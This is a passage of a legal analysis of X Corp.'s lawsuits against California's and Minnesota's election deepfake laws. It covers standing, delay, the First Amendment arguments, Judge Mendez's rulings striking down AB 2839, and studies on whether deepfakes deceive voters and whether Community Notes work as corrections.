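The decision gives both X and Minnesota an argument about standing. Franson's case showed that someone who has shared a realistic fake and wants to keep sharing them can challenge the law even if no prosecutor has threatened her. The court did not discuss whether Franson had meant to influence the election, so X can argue that it should not have to prove more about intent than she did. Minnesota can answer that the officials in her case disputed only whether the video was realistic, and that a politician who shares a clip mocking the other party's nominee plausibly wants to influence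 voters.

X might argue that the law harms it by discouraging people from posting, but after the court's treatment of Kohls's lost income, it would need evidence that this had happened. X is better placed than Kohls to find such evidence because it has the data on what its users post.

The ruling on delay would make it hard for X to get a preliminary injunction, because X sued almost two years after Minnesota passed the law and nearly ten months after the amendments took effect. Delay is less of an obstacle to the permanent injunction X requested in its complaint, and the Eighth Circuit expressly left Franson free to seek one.

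The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) cited Provinzino's ruling on delay that July, when it refused a request from xAI, Musk's AI company, to block a different Minnesota law. That law bans "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people, and xAI has appealed the denial of a preliminary injunction, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

X has filed an amended complaint. In September 2026, Ellison asked the judge to dismiss it, which is the latest reported step in the case. He argues that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

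## Whether election deepfake laws violate free speech

No court has decided X's First Amendment claims against either state. Those claims have wider implications than its Section 230 claims, because Section 230 protects only online services and people who pass on other people's posts. A ruling that the First Amendment forbids these laws could also protect the people who make deepfakes, and it would threaten similar laws elsewhere. When X sued Minnesota, at least 22 states restricted election deepfakes, according to Public Citizen figures reported in The Star.

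The First Amendment limits governments, not companies. X may delete a deepfake under its own rules, but a state needs a strong justification for ordering X to delete it or for punishing the person who posted it.

### X's objections

Both laws apply to speech because of its content, namely realistic fakes connected with elections. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few survive it. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. X Corp. adds that political speech gets the strongest protection, even when it is unfair. Its California complaint mentions an 1884 cartoon that showed James Blaine, a presidential candidate, feasting with millionaires.

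X also argues that the laws override its editorial choices. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper is when it decides what to print. A state may not interfere with those choices just to create what it considers a fairer mix of views. X makes a similar argument in its Minnesota case, according to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*.

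*Moody* helps X less than its complaint suggests. Texas wanted to change the balance of opinion on platforms, whereas California and Minnesota want to stop voters from being fooled about what a candidate said or did. The justices did not consider that interest. They also sent both cases in *Moody* back to the lower courts without deciding whether the Texas and Florida laws were valid.

The editorial argument also carries some risk for X. Section 230 covers only material that someone else supplied, so the more X describes its feed as its own speech, the easier it is to argue that Section 230 does not apply. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that Section 230 did not bar claims over TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child.

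X calls AB 2655 a prior restraint, meaning a measure that suppresses speech before a court has found it unlawful. The label is debatable because the posts are already public when someone reports them. But a platform may have to remove a post within 72 hours, before any judge has seen it. X also points out that the Ninth Circuit called a court order to take down a YouTube video a "classic prior restraint".

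X's remaining objections are that the laws are vague and that platforms will remove lawful satire when in doubt. Its complaint gives the example of a 2023 Republican video that used AI to depict the country if Joe Biden were re-elected. The caption said AI had generated the video, yet a California committee analysis cited it as an example of election misinformation. X says it cannot tell whether the video would count as satire, or whether it shows Biden doing something he did not do.

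The complaint also quotes an Assembly committee's warning that platforms "will err on the side of blocking content". A technology industry lobbyist told legislators that this already happens with copyright, because platforms avoid liability by removing whatever someone complains about. The comparison is useful but somewhat exaggerated, because copyright owners can win damages, which AB 2655 does not allow.

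Minnesota's law carries criminal penalties, and X says it will lead to "blanket censorship", according to MediaPost's *Musk's X Corp. Sues Minnesota Over Deep Fake Law*. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the company said the law would criminalize harmless speech about elections, including humor.

X already makes judgments like the ones it objects to. Its own policy lets it remove or label manipulated media likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues", and protects satire unless it causes significant confusion about whether the media is authentic. These terms are hardly more precise than California's, but X can interpret its own policy generously without anyone suing it.

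### Why falsehood is not enough

Showing that deepfakes are false is not enough for the states to win. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for Xavier Alvarez, who had been prosecuted for falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices said that the First Amendment has no general exception for lies, and that the government could have exposed such lies with a public database of medal winners. Two others applied a less demanding test but agreed that the law went too far, partly because it did not require the lie to cause specific harm.

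Those two justices, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, reasoned that a lie in politics is more likely than other lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous, because the prosecution too can change the result of an election.

States can punish defamation, fraud and other lies that cause legally recognized kinds of harm. California and X disagree about whether election deepfakes are similar enough to these lies to be punished too.

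### The states' case

The fullest defense of this kind of law is the California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025). It concerns AB 2839, the companion law covering people who post deepfakes, but most of it would also apply to AB 2655. The state accepts that strict scrutiny applies and argues that AB 2839 is one of the rare laws that pass.

Someone who hears a rumor about a candidate can ask who is spreading it and why, but a convincing deepfake seems to let voters see or hear the candidate for themselves. California argues that a candidate's own words and actions influence voters more than almost anything else. The state's main example is from January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had paid for the fake.

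California also argues that rebuttal often fails or comes too late. Its expert, the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez (not the Alvarez of the Supreme Court case), calls deepfakes "sticky" because they continue to influence people who know they are fake. They can spread faster than corrections, including in private groups where officials cannot see them. Someone who sees a fake the night before voting may never see the correction.

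The state says existing law leaves gaps. Defamation law protects a candidate's reputation but does little about a fake that undermines confidence in the vote count.

California emphasizes that AB 2839 is narrow. The law applies only for a limited period around an election, and only to realistic digital fakes likely to cause particular harms. It covers people who distribute a fake knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding the truth, which is also the standard when a public figure sues for defamation. A fake video of Newsom taking the first step on the moon would be legal, because no reasonable person would believe it. An Assembly committee said the bill focused on "communications posing the greatest threat to election integrity".

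The state adds that enforcing its law requires deciding only whether a recorded event took place, not who is right about taxes or immigration. This is a good answer to the fear that officials will become judges of political truth, but it works less well for a deceptively edited clip of something a candidate really said.

Minnesota can make most of the same arguments and add that its law applies only to people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election.

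### The rulings on AB 2839

Judge Mendez's rulings on AB 2839 are the closest any court has come to deciding the free speech question. X was not a plaintiff in that part of the case, and the law does not apply to interactive computer services. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, who post political satire, challenged the law.

Mendez issued a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024, two weeks after Kohls asked for one. He wrote that the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". The injunction blocked all of the law except a provision on disclosures in audio-only content, according to the docket published with Pollard's case summary.

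The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), dated August 29, struck down the whole law. The order accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing Supreme Court precedent, the New Hampshire calls and research on how deepfakes affect voters.

But Mendez found that AB 2839 went well beyond defamation and fraud. It covered fakes that were only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and almost anyone who saw one could sue for damages. It also favored one side of an argument by banning fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

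California had also not shown that milder measures would fail. Mendez suggested a law limited to false information about when, where or how to vote, or to lies that actually interfere with voting. The state could also pay for public education, rely on fact-checking and rebuttal, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered harm. He cited the challengers' evidence that Community Notes and Grok, the AI chatbot on X, already offer corrections on a large scale.

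A law about voting procedures would cover California's best example, the New Hampshire calls, but not a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, released the night before an election. The candidate could sue for defamation but would almost certainly not get a judgment until after the vote. Mendez did not really explain how his alternatives would deal with such a video.

His treatment of the experts is also open to question, because the two sides' experts disagreed about whether corrections work, and judges are not supposed to choose between conflicting evidence when they decide a case without a trial. But California had told the court that no important facts were in dispute, and it had the burden of proof.

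Mendez also found the law too vague. Whether a fake harms a candidate's "electoral prospects" can depend on who sees it. A video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please that candidate's supporters and repel everyone else.

### Labels on satire

AB 2839 allowed satire that would otherwise break the law if it carried a notice saying it had been manipulated for satire or parody. An early version of the bill exempted satire outright, but the Senate removed the exemption after Newsom condemned the Harris video, according to the Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025).

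California argued that the notice was a simple factual disclosure, like those in campaign finance law, so judges should review it less strictly. It pointed out that a notice in the Harris video itself, unlike the title, would have stayed with the video when Musk reposted it.

Mendez applied strict scrutiny anyway, because the rule forced satirists to say something they did not want to. The notice had to be at least as large as the largest other text in a video and stay on screen throughout. He found that it would often fill the screen and would "kill the joke".

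California offered to drop the size requirement for labels. Mendez replied that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes. That objection makes sense only if the rest of AB 2839 has already been struck down, since the law would have banned many of those fakes. His objection to the size of the label is stronger, and it leaves open whether a small, unobtrusive label could be lawful.

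### Whether California appealed

California seems to have let both AB 2839 rulings stand. It did not appeal the 2024 injunction, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, mentions only AB 2655 when describing the state's September 2025 appeal. The usual 30-day deadline to appeal passed long ago. The final injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, but anyone else California sued could rely on the same reasoning.

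Only one of California's two election deepfake laws, AB 2839, was blocked on free speech grounds. Mendez blocked the other, AB 2655, under Section 230. Fortune (2026) did not distinguish between them when it reported that free speech protections had blocked "California's law." It also reported that Minnesota's law had survived a challenge, but that law has survived only because of rulings on standing and delay.

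### Do deepfakes fool voters?

In *Declaration of John W. Ayers, Ph.D., M.A*, an expert hired by the challengers reviewed the research and concluded that California's laws would not benefit the public. The studies he discusses are more mixed than his conclusion suggests.

Barari and colleagues (2025) tested fake videos of politicians in experiments with 5,750 Americans. Up to half of the participants believed the videos, but they were about as likely to believe the same false story in text or audio. This undercuts California's claim that deepfakes are unusually deceptive, and raises the question of why the state would ban a fake video but not an equally convincing fake news article. The videos could still be harmful. The researchers ran the experiments several years before publication, and AI video has improved a great deal since then.

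Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain different versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to be unsure whether the video was real than to believe it, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. Ayers counts this as evidence against California because the deepfake mostly failed to deceive viewers. But the harms the state's expert describes include confusion and distrust.

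Dobber and colleagues (2020) used a fake video of a Dutch Christian politician joking about the crucifixion. Ayers says the video had a modest effect on viewers' opinions of the politician, even though the researchers had chosen an extreme example. None of the three experiments measured how people voted in a real election.

### Do corrections work?

Renault and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 285,000 Community Notes. Adding a note cut later reposts by 49.1 percent and made the author 80 percent more likely to delete the post, according to Ayers. These effects are large, but the study covered misleading posts in general rather than deepfakes specifically, and it measured how posts spread without testing what people believed. Renault and colleagues also warned that notes often appear too late to prevent much of the spread. California makes a similar argument. X says its faster "Lightning Notes"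 can appear within an hour.

Explanations seem to work somewhat better than bare warnings. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) showed 36 real posts to 1,810 Americans, who trusted Community Notes about 4.8 percentage points more than simple misinformation flags. AB 2655's standard label resembles a flag, but users must be able to click it for an explanation.

This research gives California some support on timing but less on its claim that deepfakes are especially dangerous. That is probably not enough to satisfy strict scrutiny, because the state has to prove that milder measures would fail, and uncertainty counts against it.

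### What carries over to AB 2655

Much of Mendez's reasoning would apply to X's case against California. AB 2655 uses nearly the same definition of materially deceptive content and the same test of harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". It also requires platforms to remove fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that help one.

Vagueness may be an even bigger problem for a platform. California defended AB 2839 partly by saying that people know whether they have altered a video. X usually doesn't know whether a user's video has been altered, and has to find out before the deadline. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness would protect X from liability for honest mistakes, but it would still have to pay to defend its decisions in court.

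Other parts of the ruling apply less well to AB 2655. Ordinary viewers cannot sue under it, nobody can win damages, and it exempts satire without requiring a notice. California can therefore argue that AB 2655 is the milder law. X would answer that the exemption does little to protect satire if platforms remove it to avoid disputes about whether it qualifies.

AB 2655's labeling requirement raises a different free speech problem, because X itself would have to describe a user's post as inauthentic. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to another California law's requirement that platforms report how they moderate certain kinds of content. That precedent should help X, though a short factual label on a particular video is easier to defend than a report on controversial categories of speech.

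### What carries over to Minnesota

Minnesota's law is harsher than AB 2839 in some ways, since it carries criminal penalties and does not exempt satire, even if it is labeled. Mendez's point about milder alternatives applies at least as strongly to Minnesota's law.

His other objections to California's law are weaker against Minnesota's. A flattering deepfake can also break Minnesota's law if the person spreading it wants to influence the election, so the law does not so clearly favor one side. Speakers also don't have to guess how voters will react, because the law depends on the speaker's own intent. These differences could make it harder for X to have the whole law struck down. Mendez reasoned that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid in every application. If Minnesota's law does not discriminate by viewpoint, *Moody* would require X to show that the law's unconstitutional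 applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

The intent requirement protects satirists less than it protects X. Minnesota does not require an intent to deceive, and most people who mock a candidate before an election hope to influence voters. Satirists' main protection is the realism requirement. Mendez read *Alvarez* to mean that even an intent to deceive and manipulate voters does not by itself remove First Amendment protection.

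Judge Provinzino excluded the declaration of Minnesota's expert, Hancock, because it contained fake citations. The exclusion hurt Hancock's credibility but didn't disprove the theory that deepfakes deceive people, and Minnesota could present other evidence if X's free speech claim goes ahead.

A federal judge in Minnesota must follow the Eighth Circuit's decisions but not Mendez's. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread falsehoods about ballot questions. It applied strict scrutiny and said the usual remedy for such lies was for opponents to answer them. Minnesota would have to persuade the court that a fake recording of a candidate is much harder to answer than an ordinary campaign lie.
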